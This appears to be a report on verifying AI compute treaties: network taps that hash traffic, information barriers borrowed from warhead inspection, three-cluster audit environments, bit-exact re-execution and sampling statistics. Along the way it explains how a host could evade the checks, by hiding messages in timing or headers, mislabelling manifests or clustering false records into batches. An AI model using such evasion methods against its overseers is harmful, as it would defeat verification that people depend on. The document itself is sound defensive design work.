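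Both sides have to trust the Hash Box. They would approve its design together, and after each use the side that supplied it would hand it to the other to take apart. This works for a cheap device that handles a few hundred files. Equipment that hashes a data centre's traffic all year has to stay in place, and neither side could dismantle it after every use.

### Hashing everything that crosses the boundary

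Cankaya and colleagues propose a design that runs continuously and needs no processor that both sides trust. Network taps, which copy traffic without interrupting it, would sit on every cable between a data centre's AI chips and the outside world. Any data the host sent out through those cables would leave a fingerprint.

Suppose two customers ask questions, and the answers are 120 and 70 tokens long. Each token leaves in its own network packet, and the two sides have agreed to hash packets in groups of 150.

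The packets first reach a gateway device that contains the tap. The device overwrites spare fields in the packets' headers and sends the packets on at fixed times, so that the host cannot hide messages in the headers or the timing. The tap hashes the packets' contents. Its first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second, and the second answer's other 40 tokens fall into the next group. The tap need not recognise where an answer begins or ends, which keeps its circuits simple and leaves little for an attacker to exploit.

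The hashes leave on an optical fibre that carries nothing else. A splitter sends one copy of the light to the inspectorate and another to the host. The host hashes its own copy of the traffic and checks that the results match the ones it received. Both sides record when each hash arrives. In his working draft, Cankaya explains that the tap should not send its own timestamps, because their last digits could conceal a message.

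The host stores the text and writes a *manifest*, a table that links each hash to the records behind it. In this example, the first hash would cover tokens 1 to 120 of the first answer and 1 to 30 of the second. The working draft suggests keeping a detailed manifest at the facility and optionally giving the inspectorate a public version with labels such as "prompt completion" or "file download", so that it can choose what kind of record to examine.

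If the inspectorate challenges the first hash, the host looks it up in the manifest and puts both questions and answers into the audit environment, an isolated set of computers at the facility. The computers rebuild the 150 packets, hash them and compare the result with the hash the inspectorate originally received.

The taps sit behind the point where the facility decrypts incoming traffic, so the hashes cover readable text. Some operators also encrypt traffic inside the building, in which case the taps would hash the encrypted version and the host would have to keep the keys along with the records.

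### Working without a chip that both sides trust

The inspectorate supplies the chip that computes the hashes, so the host cannot be sure what is inside a device that handles its secrets. Cankaya notes that researchers have shown a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the trace chemicals in its silicon. The change adds no circuits and is nearly impossible to see, even with an electron microscope.

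In this design the host can protect its secrets even if the chip is compromised. Everything the chip sends goes down a fibre that the host can read, and the host knows what the correct hash should be. The hashes then pass through the host's own device, which turns the light into an electrical signal and back into light at regular intervals. This removes any data hidden in the timing or the light itself.

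That device could alter the hashes, so a second splitter returns a copy of the device's output to the inspectorate's chip, which compares it with what the chip sent. The parts that both sides have to trust are optical and do no computing. The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can check with a microscope.

The gateway also needs random numbers to overwrite the spare header fields, and neither side would trust the other to choose them. Each side therefore picks a number and commits to it before either reveals its choice. They then combine the two numbers by writing 1 where the digits differ and 0 where they match. If the host picks 1011 and the inspectorate picks 0110, the result is 1101. Neither side can steer the result, because each had to choose before seeing the other's number.

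One unresolved problem is that a dishonest tap could send out 32 bytes of secrets before anybody noticed, unless the host's device holds back each hash until the host has checked it. Cankaya also asks what alarm channel would be secure enough when the two sides' processors disagree, but has no answer yet.

Nobody has built the complete gateway, which Cankaya and colleagues call "conceptual for now", but most of its parts exist. Optical splitters are ordinary commercial products, and the German stock exchange uses 60 programmable network devices to copy and time-stamp trading traffic. Researchers at Rice University have used a commercial switch to scrub packet headers at 100 gigabits a second, but a treaty would probably require a purpose-built device that is harder to sabotage. Cankaya and colleagues have run their own scrubbing method only as a software simulation, at about 39 megabits a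 second. They expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. It would probably take much longer to show that the device can withstand a hostile state that owns the building, a threat that stock exchanges have not faced.

### Lost records, false labels and hidden exits

If the host deletes a record, the inspectorate has only 32 bytes, which prove that something crossed the cable but not what it was. Cankaya would treat a record that is missing or doesn't match as a failed challenge, which gives the host a strong reason to keep backups.

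Accidental damage to the data can look the same as cheating. In the example, one damaged byte would make the hash fail for all 150 packets. Larger groups need fewer hashes, but one damaged byte then affects more packets, and each check takes more work. A single hash could cover a month of traffic, but the inspectorate would have to recheck the whole month to test it.

The inspectorate could also lose evidence by hashing packet headers, which operators rarely keep for long. Once the host discarded them, nobody could reproduce the hash. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* therefore says that the tap should hash only the contents, or that somebody must store the headers, which would roughly triple the inspectorate's storage. Hashing only the contents also looks more secure, because headers contain network addresses, and a thief who stole them from the inspectorate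 would learn which machines had been communicating.

The host writes the manifest, so it can be false. The audit environment would expose a wrong label on any record the inspectorate challenged. But a host could label the results of a forbidden job "file download" and hope that inspectors look only at customers' answers. The inspectorate should therefore draw some challenges at random from all the hashes, whatever their labels. If 1% of the entries were false, 300 random challenges would find at least one with 95% probability, whatever the manifest's size. If only 0.1% were false, the same probability would require about 3,000 challenges.

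Traffic that avoids the tap leaves no hash. The design assumes that data can leave only through the tapped cables, and Cankaya and colleagues rely on physical monitoring to guard against hidden cables, radio signals and transmission over power lines. The host might also try to drop hashes before they reach the inspectorate. Cankaya suggests that taps could sign the roots of a growing Merkle tree, so that the inspectorate could detect a missing hash.

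Taps at the boundary also do not stop forbidden work inside the building. They make it hard to get the results out, which matters much more for a trained model of several terabytes than for an answer of a few words. Taps on the cables between the chips would help, but those cables carry far more traffic. Cankaya puts the upfront cost of boundary taps at less than 0.01% of the data centre's cost, and the upfront cost of internal taps at roughly 0.2% to 1.5%.

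Storage is affordable even on pessimistic assumptions. Cankaya and colleagues consider a site with 100,000 AI chips that produces 200 million tokens a second all year, with every token wrapped in 200 bytes of formatting and hashed separately. The inspectorate would receive 200 petabytes of hashes a year, and the host would store 1,260 petabytes of text. The host's drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. That figure leaves out spare copies and the machines to run the drives. Hashing packets in groups of 150 would cut the hashes to about 1.3 petabytes a year. The estimate covers only answers to customers, and the paper lists the actual mix of traffic at an AI data centre's boundary as an open question.

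The bigger problem for the host may be the added risk of leaks, because it would have to keep customers' conversations for as long as the inspectorate could issue a challenge.

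## Information barriers in warhead verification

A commitment shows whether a record has changed, but somebody still has to examine the record to learn whether the host broke the rules. Weapons laboratories have worked on a similar problem since the late 1980s. If two states agreed to dismantle nuclear warheads, each would want proof that the other wasn't handing over dummies and keeping the real weapons. An inspector could recognise a warhead by its radiation, but the same measurement would help a rival work out the design. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues warn in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (2026) that leaked details, such as how to make a warhead smaller, could help other states or groups build weapons of their own.

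An information barrier shows the inspector only a result, such as a green or red light. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) treat the barrier as a substitute for a third party whom both sides would trust with the secret.

### From the detector to the light

In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) describe a prototype simple enough to follow from start to finish. It runs on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s.

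The warhead sits in its container and gives off gamma rays. Some of them hit a crystal of sodium iodide, which flashes, and a light sensor turns each flash into a voltage pulse. The height of the pulse depends on the energy of the ray. A circuit board in the computer measures each pulse and sorts it into one of 256 channels. The computer stops after 262,144 pulses, which takes just over two minutes at a typical rate of 2,000 a second. It now holds a spectrum, a count of the rays detected at each energy. The spectrum is secret because it depends on which radioactive materials the warhead contains, how much of each it contains and how the designers arranged them.

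The computer then merges the channels into 12 broad bins and compares them with the bins from a reference warhead:

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

Mᵢ is the count in bin i for the object under inspection, and Tᵢ is the count for the reference. Suppose there were only three bins, with reference counts of 100, 200 and 300. Because radiation varies randomly, a genuine warhead might give 110, 190 and 300, for a χ² of 1.5. A dummy might give 160, 190 and 250, for a χ² of about 45. If the two sides had agreed on a limit of 10, the genuine warhead would get a green light and the dummy a red one. The prototype shows its results on a monitor, but Kütt and Glaser expect that a version for real inspections would have only a few small lights.

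The timing of the light can leak information. Because the computer waits for a fixed number of pulses, an object that was twice as radioactive would produce a result in half the time. *Trusted Processor*, a joint paper by Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues from a Russian weapons laboratory and Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes a device that prevents this by always showing the result after the same interval. The device also has a shielded case and filters on its cables to block stray signals. If anybody opens the case during a measurement, sensors wipe the memory and cut the power to the detectors. Kryukov and colleagues decided against masking stray signals with radio noise because an extra transmitter would make both sides more suspicious of the device.

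### Attributes and templates

The Apple IIe performs a *template* check, which tests whether an object matches a reference item. The alternative is an *attribute* check, which tests whether the object has properties the two sides have agreed on. They might agree, for example, that a warhead of a given type must contain more than two kilograms of plutonium. If the barrier measured 3.1 kilograms, it would show a green light without revealing the figure.

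An attribute check needs to store only the agreed limits, which both sides already know. But a host could pass the two-kilogram test with a plain lump of plutonium. In *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017) point out that any list of attributes may be incomplete in this way, and that the list may itself be sensitive because it has to describe real warheads.

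A template check is harder to fool than an attribute check. It can also use a cheaper detector and take minutes, while an attribute check may take hours. However, somebody has to store the secret reference measurement between inspections, where the host cannot alter it and the inspector cannot read it. Glaser's *Hardware Security at the Limit* (2018) proposes storing it on punched cards, in which nobody can hide a circuit.

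The reference must also come from a real warhead, or every matching dummy will pass. Vavrek and colleagues suggest that inspectors arrive unannounced at a randomly chosen launch site and pick a warhead from a missile on active duty. A host would take a great risk by keeping dummies on its missiles to deceive inspectors. Vavrek and colleagues still consider the question open, because a full answer depends on classified knowledge of how a state moves and guards its warheads.

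### The last person to touch the equipment

The host has to certify that the barrier will not reveal secrets, and the inspector has to authenticate it by checking that it is genuine and reports truthfully. Either task is fairly easy alone, but anyone who handles the device in private can alter it, so each side wants to be the last to handle it privately. In *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, Brotz recommends treating whichever side last had sole control of a device as its supplier, even if it came from an ordinary shop.

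If the host has the device last, it could install a hidden switch that lets the device work correctly on test samples but show a green light for a dummy during the real inspection. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, warns that performance testing will not find such a switch. The inspector cannot look for it by taking the device apart afterwards, because by then the device may contain traces of the secret measurement. If the inspector has the device last, it could install a hidden transmitter or memory chip.

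In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) propose that the two sides design the information barrier together and each keep an identical reference copy. The host then builds or receives several units and certifies them all. The inspector randomly chooses one unit for the inspection and at least one other to take home and dismantle. The host never has to let the inspector alter the unit that will measure its warhead, and cannot know in advance which unit that will be.

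Protection against rigged units depends on how many units the inspector dismantles. If the inspector uses one of ten units and dismantles another, the host does best by rigging five. This gives a 28% chance that the inspector uses a rigged unit and dismantles an unaltered one (5/10 × 5/9). If the inspector dismantles five units, the host does best by rigging only one, and its chance of success falls to 10%. Both figures assume that the inspector recognises a rigged unit on taking it apart and that nobody swaps the units after the inspector chooses them. Both sides therefore have to guard the units until the inspection, which MacArthur and colleagues admit could become cumbersome and expensive.

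Kowitt and colleagues describe the reverse arrangement, in which the inspector supplies n copies, the host destroys all but two in testing, and the remaining two are used interchangeably. They put the chance of an undetected malicious substitution at 2/[n(n − 1)], or about 2% for ten copies. This is the chance that the two remaining copies are the two the inspector rigged. If one rigged copy were enough to steal the secret, the inspector could rig only one, which would escape testing 20% of the time.

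Buying parts anonymously also makes cheating harder. Tolk recommends this for both hardware and software, so that an adversary does not know which items to tamper with. He also suggests buying enough processors and memory chips at the start to last the whole inspection programme, preferably from a single production batch, which makes them easier to compare.

Simpler electronics would leave fewer places to hide a switch. Kryukov and colleagues use no operating system, write their software in assembly language and use circuit boards with only two layers, so that an inspector can see every connection without an X-ray. But their processor is still a modern chip, and they accept that it might contain a "shadow processor". They shield the chip so that no outside signal can activate the shadow processor. Shielding would not stop a switch that responded to something inside the case, such as the chip's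 age or temperature.

Brotz, Polack and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, have the host and the inspector each supply parts of the information barrier. The barrier has a "red" side, which handles the secret measurement, and a "black" side, which receives only the result. The host supplies the red side's hardware, and the inspector supplies its firmware, the low-level program that runs on it. Each party also brings its own black side, so neither has to trust an indicator light built by the other.

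This arrangement seems promising because each side controls the part it worries about most. The host knows that the inspector has not put a transmitter in the red side, and the inspector knows which calculation the device is supposed to perform. The host would still have to read the firmware carefully, since a program could hide secret data in its output. The inspector would need some assurance that the host's hardware runs the program as written. The published summary reports no tests of the complete system.

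### Forty years of prototypes

Laboratories have built barriers with electronics of very different complexity. Kütt and Glaser list most of the processors in the table below.

| Barrier | Origin | Type of check | Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIVET | Brookhaven National Laboratory, from the late 1980s | Attribute | 16-bit Intel 186 with custom software |
| AMS/IB | US laboratories for the Trilateral Initiative, around 2000 | Attribute | Five computers |
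| TRIS | Sandia, around 2001 | Template | Two computers, one red and one black |
| UK-Norway barrier | British and Norwegian project, from 2007 | Attribute | 8-bit microcontroller |
| IBX II | Kütt and Glaser, 2019 | Template | 8-bit MOS 6502 in an Apple IIe |
| Analogue barrier | MIT and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, 2026 | Template | About 500 analogue parts and no processor |

CIVET came closest to real use. *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification* (Zuhoski, Indusi and Vanier, 1999) reports that it checked warheads and warhead components in exercises run by the US energy and defence departments. The exercises show that a barrier can work on real weapons. Because they were US exercises, they cannot show whether a rival state would have trusted the result, or whether the United States would have let that rival inspect the machine.

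The Trilateral Initiative brought together the United States, Russia and the IAEA. Its American-built barrier measured six attributes with a gamma-ray detector and a neutron detector. It used five computers, four to collect data and one to combine the results. A later version in the same family used only one computer for the measurements, but that computer ran Windows XP, which no inspector could realistically check line by line. Kütt and Glaser observe that the developers of most barriers praised simplicity but didn't achieve it.

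The UK-Norway project was the first in which a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them jointly developed an information barrier. Its first device tested for cobalt-60, a stand-in for weapons material, and its second was designed to measure the ratio of two plutonium isotopes. The project published its circuit diagrams and software.

Kütt and Glaser chose the 6502 processor because it has only 4,237 transistors, while a modern chip has billions. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, mapped its circuits and built a working replica from individual transistors. It dates from the 1970s, when nobody could have planned to sabotage a warhead inspection decades later. In tests, the barrier compared a cobalt source with its own template 150 times, then repeated this with a cobalt source that had a little caesium added. The two sets of scores did not overlap. However, the tests used only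 small laboratory sources, and Kütt and Glaser were still looking for a way to confirm that a particular old chip matched the known design.

Kowitt and colleagues' information barrier has no processor. It fires neutrons through an object and counts those that arrive within chosen time intervals. Slower neutrons arrive later, so each interval corresponds to a range of energies. Uranium-235, the kind used in weapons, absorbs many neutrons at one energy. The barrier counts neutrons in a range around that energy and in another range where uranium absorbs few, and the inspector divides the first count by the second. The ratio was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for a dummy made of depleted uranium, a difference of six times the measurement uncertainty.

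The analogue design makes inspection much easier, since only 15 of its roughly 500 parts carry the detector's raw signal, and people can X-ray or test each one. The detector, cables and neutron source would also need checking. But changing the question the circuit answers means rebuilding part of it. The headline result also reflects favourable conditions, because it leaves out the days when the neutron source was unstable. Kowitt and colleagues have not yet tried plutonium or a dummy with the right materials in the wrong shape.

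In this design, the inspector sees two numbers instead of just a light, and those numbers could reveal something about the warhead. To prevent this, the host puts a uranium foil of secret thickness in the neutron beam. The inspector can tell whether two objects give the same ratio through the same foil, but not how much of the effect comes from the warhead.

### Comparing warheads without recording the secret

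In 2014, Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a method of warhead verification based on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The detectors never contain a readable secret as long as the host is honest and makes no mistakes, whereas an ordinary information barrier is used to protect a secret that has already been recorded.

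Philippe, Glaser and colleagues explain the method with marbles in INMM's *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014), a collection of workshop papers. Alice has two cups and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles, without telling him the number. If each cup holds 30 marbles, she puts 70 in each of two buckets. Bob decides which cup to pour into which bucket and then counts the marbles. He finds 100 in each bucket, as he would have if each cup had held 10 marbles or 90.

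If the cups differ, Alice has to guess which bucket Bob will choose for each. Suppose the cups hold 30 and 40 marbles and she puts 70 and 60 in the buckets. If Bob pairs them as she hopes, he finds 100 in each. If he swaps them, he finds 90 and 110. She has a 50% chance of passing the test once and about a 3% chance of passing it five times in a row.

One method of warhead inspection places a neutron source on one side of the object and a grid of detectors on the other. The detectors contain a gel full of tiny droplets, and a passing neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble. The host can put bubbles in the gel before the inspection, and these look the same as the ones that form during it.

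Suppose the two sides agree that every detector should end up with 1,000 bubbles. The host knows that its warhead lets through enough neutrons to make 300, 550 and 800 bubbles in three detectors, so it preloads them with 700, 450 and 200. It prepares a second set in the same way for the reference warhead, and the inspector chooses which set goes behind which object. If the warheads match, every detector shows about 1,000 bubbles and the inspector sees a flat grey image. If one is a dummy that lets through enough neutrons to make 650 bubbles in the middle detector, that detector shows about 1,100.

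The random variation in the counts could also reveal the secret. A count that averages 300 typically varies by about 17, the square root of 300, and one that averages 800 varies by about 28. If the host preloaded exact numbers, an inspector who repeated the measurement many times could work out the hidden counts from how much the totals varied. The host therefore makes the preloads vary randomly too, so that the total varies by about 32, the square root of 1,000, regardless of the warhead's design.

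That variation also limits how small a change the inspector can detect. In the example, the dummy's extra 100 bubbles are about three times the normal variation, so they would probably stand out, but an extra 20 would not. If the sides agreed on 10,000 bubbles per detector and measured for longer, the extra 20 would become an extra 200, twice the normal variation of 100.

The early results came from computer simulations with 367 detectors. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reports a later laboratory test with arrangements of aluminium and steel cubes. The test showed that the method could tell whether two objects matched without revealing their shape or composition.

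The method has two serious weaknesses. The first is that the inspector could see an image of the warhead if the host preloads the wrong number of bubbles or mixes up the detectors. This risk discourages cheating, but an honest host could also make such an error, and the INMM paper suggests that the system might need a safeguard against human error. The second is that fast neutrons pass through some different materials in much the same way. Vavrek and colleagues warn that the original version could therefore miss a dummy made of carefully chosen substitutes. Researchers have proposed using neutrons of several energies to make this deception harder.

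*Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016) describes an alternative developed at MIT that is better at identifying materials and protects the secret without electronics or software. A beam of high-energy photons passes through the warhead and hits a foil made of similar materials. Each isotope absorbs photons at its own energies, so the warhead weakens the signal that the foil gives off. A strong signal could come from a thin warhead component and a thin foil or from a thicker component and a thicker foil. The inspector does not know the foil's thickness but can compare the signals from two warheads.

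In a simulation with a model of a Soviet warhead, a pair of 21-second measurements exposed a standard set of dummies more than 99.9% of the time, MIT News reported. Vavrek and colleagues later tested the principle with real materials, using depleted uranium and plastic as a mock warhead and replacing the uranium with lead to make a dummy. The method distinguished the two with high confidence. But the inspector sees a whole spectrum, so the method is not strictly zero-knowledge, and Vavrek and colleagues acknowledge some uncertainty about how much it might reveal.

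The MIT researchers wanted to avoid electronics because, as Vavrek and colleagues write, the absence of back doors in an electronic barrier "may never be satisfactorily proven". Physical methods reduce that problem but still use some electronics. The MIT experiment used electronic photon detectors, and even the bubble method needs an electronically controlled neutron source. However, the host does not have to rely on these devices to keep a secret, so it can let the inspector examine them.

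### Why no treaty has used one

No information barrier is publicly known to have been used to check a warhead under a treaty in force. The main nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow counted missiles, bombers and the warheads deployed on them. Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues, in *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*, note that inspectors under two of these treaties, START and New START, used radiation detectors only to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear. That check needs no barrier, because an object with no nuclear material has no warhead design to reveal. New START expired in February 2026. Kowitt and colleagues say that no state has yet tried to verify the dismantling of warheads under an agreement with another state.

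Kütt and Glaser blame distrust of electronics for the lack of a successful information barrier. The host has to trust the barrier enough to let it measure classified objects, and the inspector has to trust it enough to rely on the result. Kütt and Glaser say that after thirty years of research, no system had satisfied both at once. Their argument is strong because the laboratories involved had money, expertise and access to real weapons.

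States also had little immediate need for a barrier, because missiles and bombers were easier to count than warheads and gave a reasonable idea of how many weapons a country could use. When the MIT method appeared in 2016, James Acton, an arms control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, told MIT News that relations between the United States and Russia left no prospect of a new treaty in the near future. It is therefore hard to know whether two governments that badly wanted to dismantle warheads would have accepted an imperfect barrier. MacArthur and colleagues assume that both sides want the agreement to succeed and that each will restrain itself as host because it will later be the inspector, but neither assumption has faced a real test.

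Some recent research returns to complex computing and tries to protect it with better software. Negus, Goss and colleagues (2024) object that existing barriers usually need custom hardware, have limited processing power and restrict where people can analyse the data (*A Software-Based Information Barrier for Nuclear Arms Control*). Another proposal, *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads*, would use a neural network to assess a measurement while the data stays encrypted. These approaches may suit AI facilities better than an Apple IIe does, but both sides would have to trust much more complicated mathematics and code.

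### What carries over to AI facilities

The procedures for building trust in an information barrier would work in a data centre with few changes. An AI host and inspectorate could design the audit environment together, pick computers at random to dismantle, and divide the hardware and firmware between them, as Brotz and colleagues suggest. They could also show every verdict after a fixed delay. MacArthur and colleagues want a barrier to hold no secrets once it is switched off, which would be a useful rule for any machine that processes a host's model or its customers' conversations.

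Checking an item against a reference is easier for AI models than for warheads. Two genuine warheads never give exactly the same reading, so the sides have to negotiate how much difference to allow. Comparing hashes is enough for AI models because copies can be identical to the last bit. A hash is also less dangerous to store than a warhead's spectrum, though the inspectorate would still have to confirm which model the chips are running.

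Very simple processors are too slow to help much. The Apple IIe needs about 50 microseconds to record one pulse as a single byte, so it would take more than three years just to read the two terabytes of a trillion-weight model. The barrier for an AI facility will therefore need fast modern chips, the kind that warhead inspectors have been unable to trust. Physical zero-knowledge methods do not obviously solve this problem either, because they compare how objects absorb radiation, and an AI computation has no comparable physical signature that identifies it reliably.

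A warhead also stays in its container, so inspectors can measure it again if a detector fails. An AI computation is over in seconds, and the inspectorate can examine it later only if the host kept the records.

The biggest difference between warhead verification and AI inspection is how much the questions can vary. A warhead barrier checks whether one object matches a template or has a few agreed properties, and the two sides can spend years examining a machine built only for that check. An AI inspectorate might need to check one month whether a model is on the approved list, and the next month whether a customer's conversation contains a new kind of weapons work. *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control Applications* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2023) suggests using the same trusted hardware for different measurements and changing only its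 program. With that design, an AI inspectorate would not have to certify new equipment for every question, but the host would still have to check each new program for leaks, and the inspectorate would have to check that the equipment was running it.

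## Checking AI workloads on site and releasing only a verdict

An inspectorate cannot examine AI records at a useful speed without modern chips, and neither side will trust chips that the other supplied. Cankaya's working draft therefore proposes an audit environment with at least three small clusters, one each for the host, the inspectorate and a third party. Each party trusts only its own. The clusters have different hardware, software and suppliers, and none is connected to an outside network. All of them examine the same record, and a verdict leaves the building only if they agree. Aircraft, trains and spacecraft already carry computers that check each other like this, though usually to detect faults rather than spying.

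### From challenge to verdict

In the earlier example of two customers' answers, the tap's first hash covered 120 tokens of one answer and 30 of the other. Three weeks later, the inspectorate picks that hash at random and challenges it.

The challenge enters the audit environment along an optical fibre that carries light only inwards. The sending end has a laser and no sensor, and the receiving end has a sensor and no laser. The host watches the fibre through splitters, so it would notice any light coming back out.

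The host then supplies the two questions and answers, the matching part of its manifest, the model, and a technical description of how it ran the job. Splitters give every cluster an identical copy. Each cluster first checks the record against the inspectorate's hash. If the record is missing or does not match, the process stops.

If the hashes match, each cluster reruns the questions through the model and checks that the answers match the recorded ones. Without this check, a host could answer customers with a forbidden model and list an approved one in its manifest. Each cluster then screens the job against the treaty's rules, for instance by looking up the model's hash on the approved list and searching the text for forbidden tasks.

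Finally, the clusters compare their verdicts. If they agree, the verdict leaves through a device that removes hidden signals, and both sides receive it. A clean result may contain only the hashes that the inspectorate challenged. If the clusters find a violation, the message can identify the hashes of the suspicious records. If the clusters disagree, no verdict leaves, and the disagreement prompts an investigation.

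Because all three clusters must agree, the host could deny the inspectorate a verdict by programming its own cluster to object whenever the other two found a violation. Repeated objections would look suspicious, and Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance how many such faults they will tolerate.

Even a state's own AI chips may be too complicated for it to trust. Cankaya therefore divides each cluster into a very simple computer, which its owner can check thoroughly, and ordinary AI chips that do the heavy calculation. The simple computer gives the chips the job's inputs but withholds the result that the host claimed, so a sabotaged chip has to do the calculation to match that result and can't just copy it.

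The clusters also have to erase the data they have processed. Cankaya describes a test that could confirm this, in which someone fills a machine's entire memory with random data and then requests randomly chosen pieces of it by a deadline. If the machine returns the right data on time, and could not have fetched it from another machine, it has no room left for a stolen model. He expects the test to take tens of minutes for the working memory of a large group of AI servers and hours for their drives.

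An audit environment might fit in three server racks, which would make it much easier to guard than a whole data centre. But each additional environment is another place where secrets could leak. Cankaya leaves open whether each facility should have its own or several should share one. Sharing would mean fewer rooms to guard, but hosts would have to send their secrets to the shared environment in encrypted form.

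### Why re-execution has to be exact

Running the same model on the same question can give slightly different numbers, because chips round after each addition and the result depends on the order in which they add. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A language model performs billions of such additions for every token, and a small difference can change which word it chooses.

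Baker and colleagues warn that an inspectorate may struggle to reproduce even an honest host's work. It could accept a close match instead. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes measuring how well a permitted computation predicts each token that left the building. The better the prediction, the less room the host has to smuggle out the results of hidden work, though some room always remains. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that a host could use that room to hide messages in its answers, or to alter its software and run undeclared work beside the declared job.

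He also argues that most of the apparent randomness is avoidable. The order of additions is usually fixed by the hardware, the software and the size of the job. The exception is a kind of instruction called an *atomic* operation, with which parallel parts of a chip add to a shared total in whatever order they happen to finish. If the host avoids these, an inspectorate can reproduce its inference to the last bit from five pieces of information:

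- the model of chip
- the exact weights, in the number format the host used
- the way the host divided the model among its chips
- the versions of all the software, including any custom code
- the batch size, which is how many requests the chips processed together at each step

Only the batch size changes while the model is running, and recording it takes one whole number per step. The list covers only the arithmetic, so the host would also have to log the settings that control how the model chooses words, such as how much randomness is allowed.

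Cankaya tested this by running two widely used inference programs, unmodified, on rented Nvidia chips. Repeated runs under the same conditions gave identical bits, even on different physical copies of the same chip. Changing the batch size often changed the numbers, but changing the content of neighbouring requests never did. The only runs he could not reproduce involved certain models with compressed weights, and he traced the problem to software that used atomic operations. An update between two versions of Nvidia's software shifted the model's internal values by 1% to 5%, so the host has to log the versions.

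He then wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor. In one test, on part of a model with 4 billion weights, it predicted all 71 million intermediate values exactly. An inspectorate with such a program could check the host's work without using the host's kind of chip, but the check would be slow. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, Cankaya calculates that three server processors could recheck 3,200 typical requests a day, and that about 275 could recheck ten times as many requests, each much longer. He expects that imitating the rounding would require at least ten times as many processors, or about 30 for the first workload and 2,750 for the second.

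*Signed but Steerable* (2026) gives a reason for caution about the fifth item on the list. It reports measurements on embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search engines. As in Cankaya's tests, repeated runs matched and the batch size could change the results. But with one compressed number format, the results changed by up to 0.03 depending on what else was in the batch. A host using that format would have to store whole batches, and a challenge to one customer's conversation would also bring other customers' conversations from the same batch into the audit environment.

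Some developers now use software whose results do not depend on the batch size. One version cut the number of requests a chip could handle by about 20%, according to Cankaya, while the Chinese company DeepSeek claims a minimal slowdown for its own. Such software makes re-execution simpler, but the rounding no longer shows how many requests the chips were actually processing. This matters for a training limit because, as Baker and colleagues point out, a host might overstate how much computing its declared jobs need. If it declared 100 chip-hours for a job that took 60, it would have 40 left for something else. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require hosts to use software whose rounding depends on the batch size.

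### How many records to check

Re-executing everything would roughly double the host's computing bill, so the inspectorate checks a random sample. If a share p of the records is false and the inspectorate checks n of them, the probability of finding at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The earlier figures of 300 and 3,000 challenges come from this calculation. If 1% of records are false, the chance that 300 checks all find true ones is 0.99^300, or 4.9%, so P is about 95%. An inspectorate that checks 300 records and finds none false can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that under 1% of the records are false. By the same reasoning, 3,000 checks that find no false records support a limit of 0.1%. The limit is approximately three divided by the number of checks.

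The method is practical for large facilities because the number of checks does not grow with the size of the facility. But if there are 10 million records a day, 0.1% is still 10,000, far more than the few dozen conversations that might be enough to design a weapon.

The longer a host keeps cheating, the more likely it is to be caught, as the earlier example of a year's sample showed. Cankaya designs for a host that wants to avoid detection, and such a host fails the first time it is caught.

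All this assumes that the records are chosen at random, that they are complete and that every check catches any fault present. The first assumption is easy to break by accident. Cankaya's figure of 3,200 requests comes from 50 batches of 64. If 0.1% of requests were false and scattered evenly, that sample would have a 96% chance of catching at least one. If the host packed its false requests into whole batches, the sample would amount to only 50 checks, and the chance would fall to about 5%.

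Inspectors cannot sample a job that left no record, so complete coverage depends on the taps and on physical security. Comparing two hashes catches practically every difference, but searching text for weapons work is less reliable. If the search caught only 60% of violations, 300 clean checks would support an upper limit of 1.7% on the share of jobs in violation, instead of 1%.

### Trusted execution environments

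A trusted execution environment could replace the three clusters with one protected machine. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. The chip encrypts whatever it holds in memory, so the machine's owner cannot read it. It also produces an *attestation*, a signed hash of the software it is running. Someone far away can check the signature and confirm that the hash matches the software they expect before sending their data.

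The first test with an AI company and a government body was tiny. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes how Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute tried the non-profit's software in 2024 on GPT-2, an old public model, with a public set of biology questions. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) adds that the sample had five rows. The test showed that the parts worked together, but it used nothing that either side needed to keep secret.

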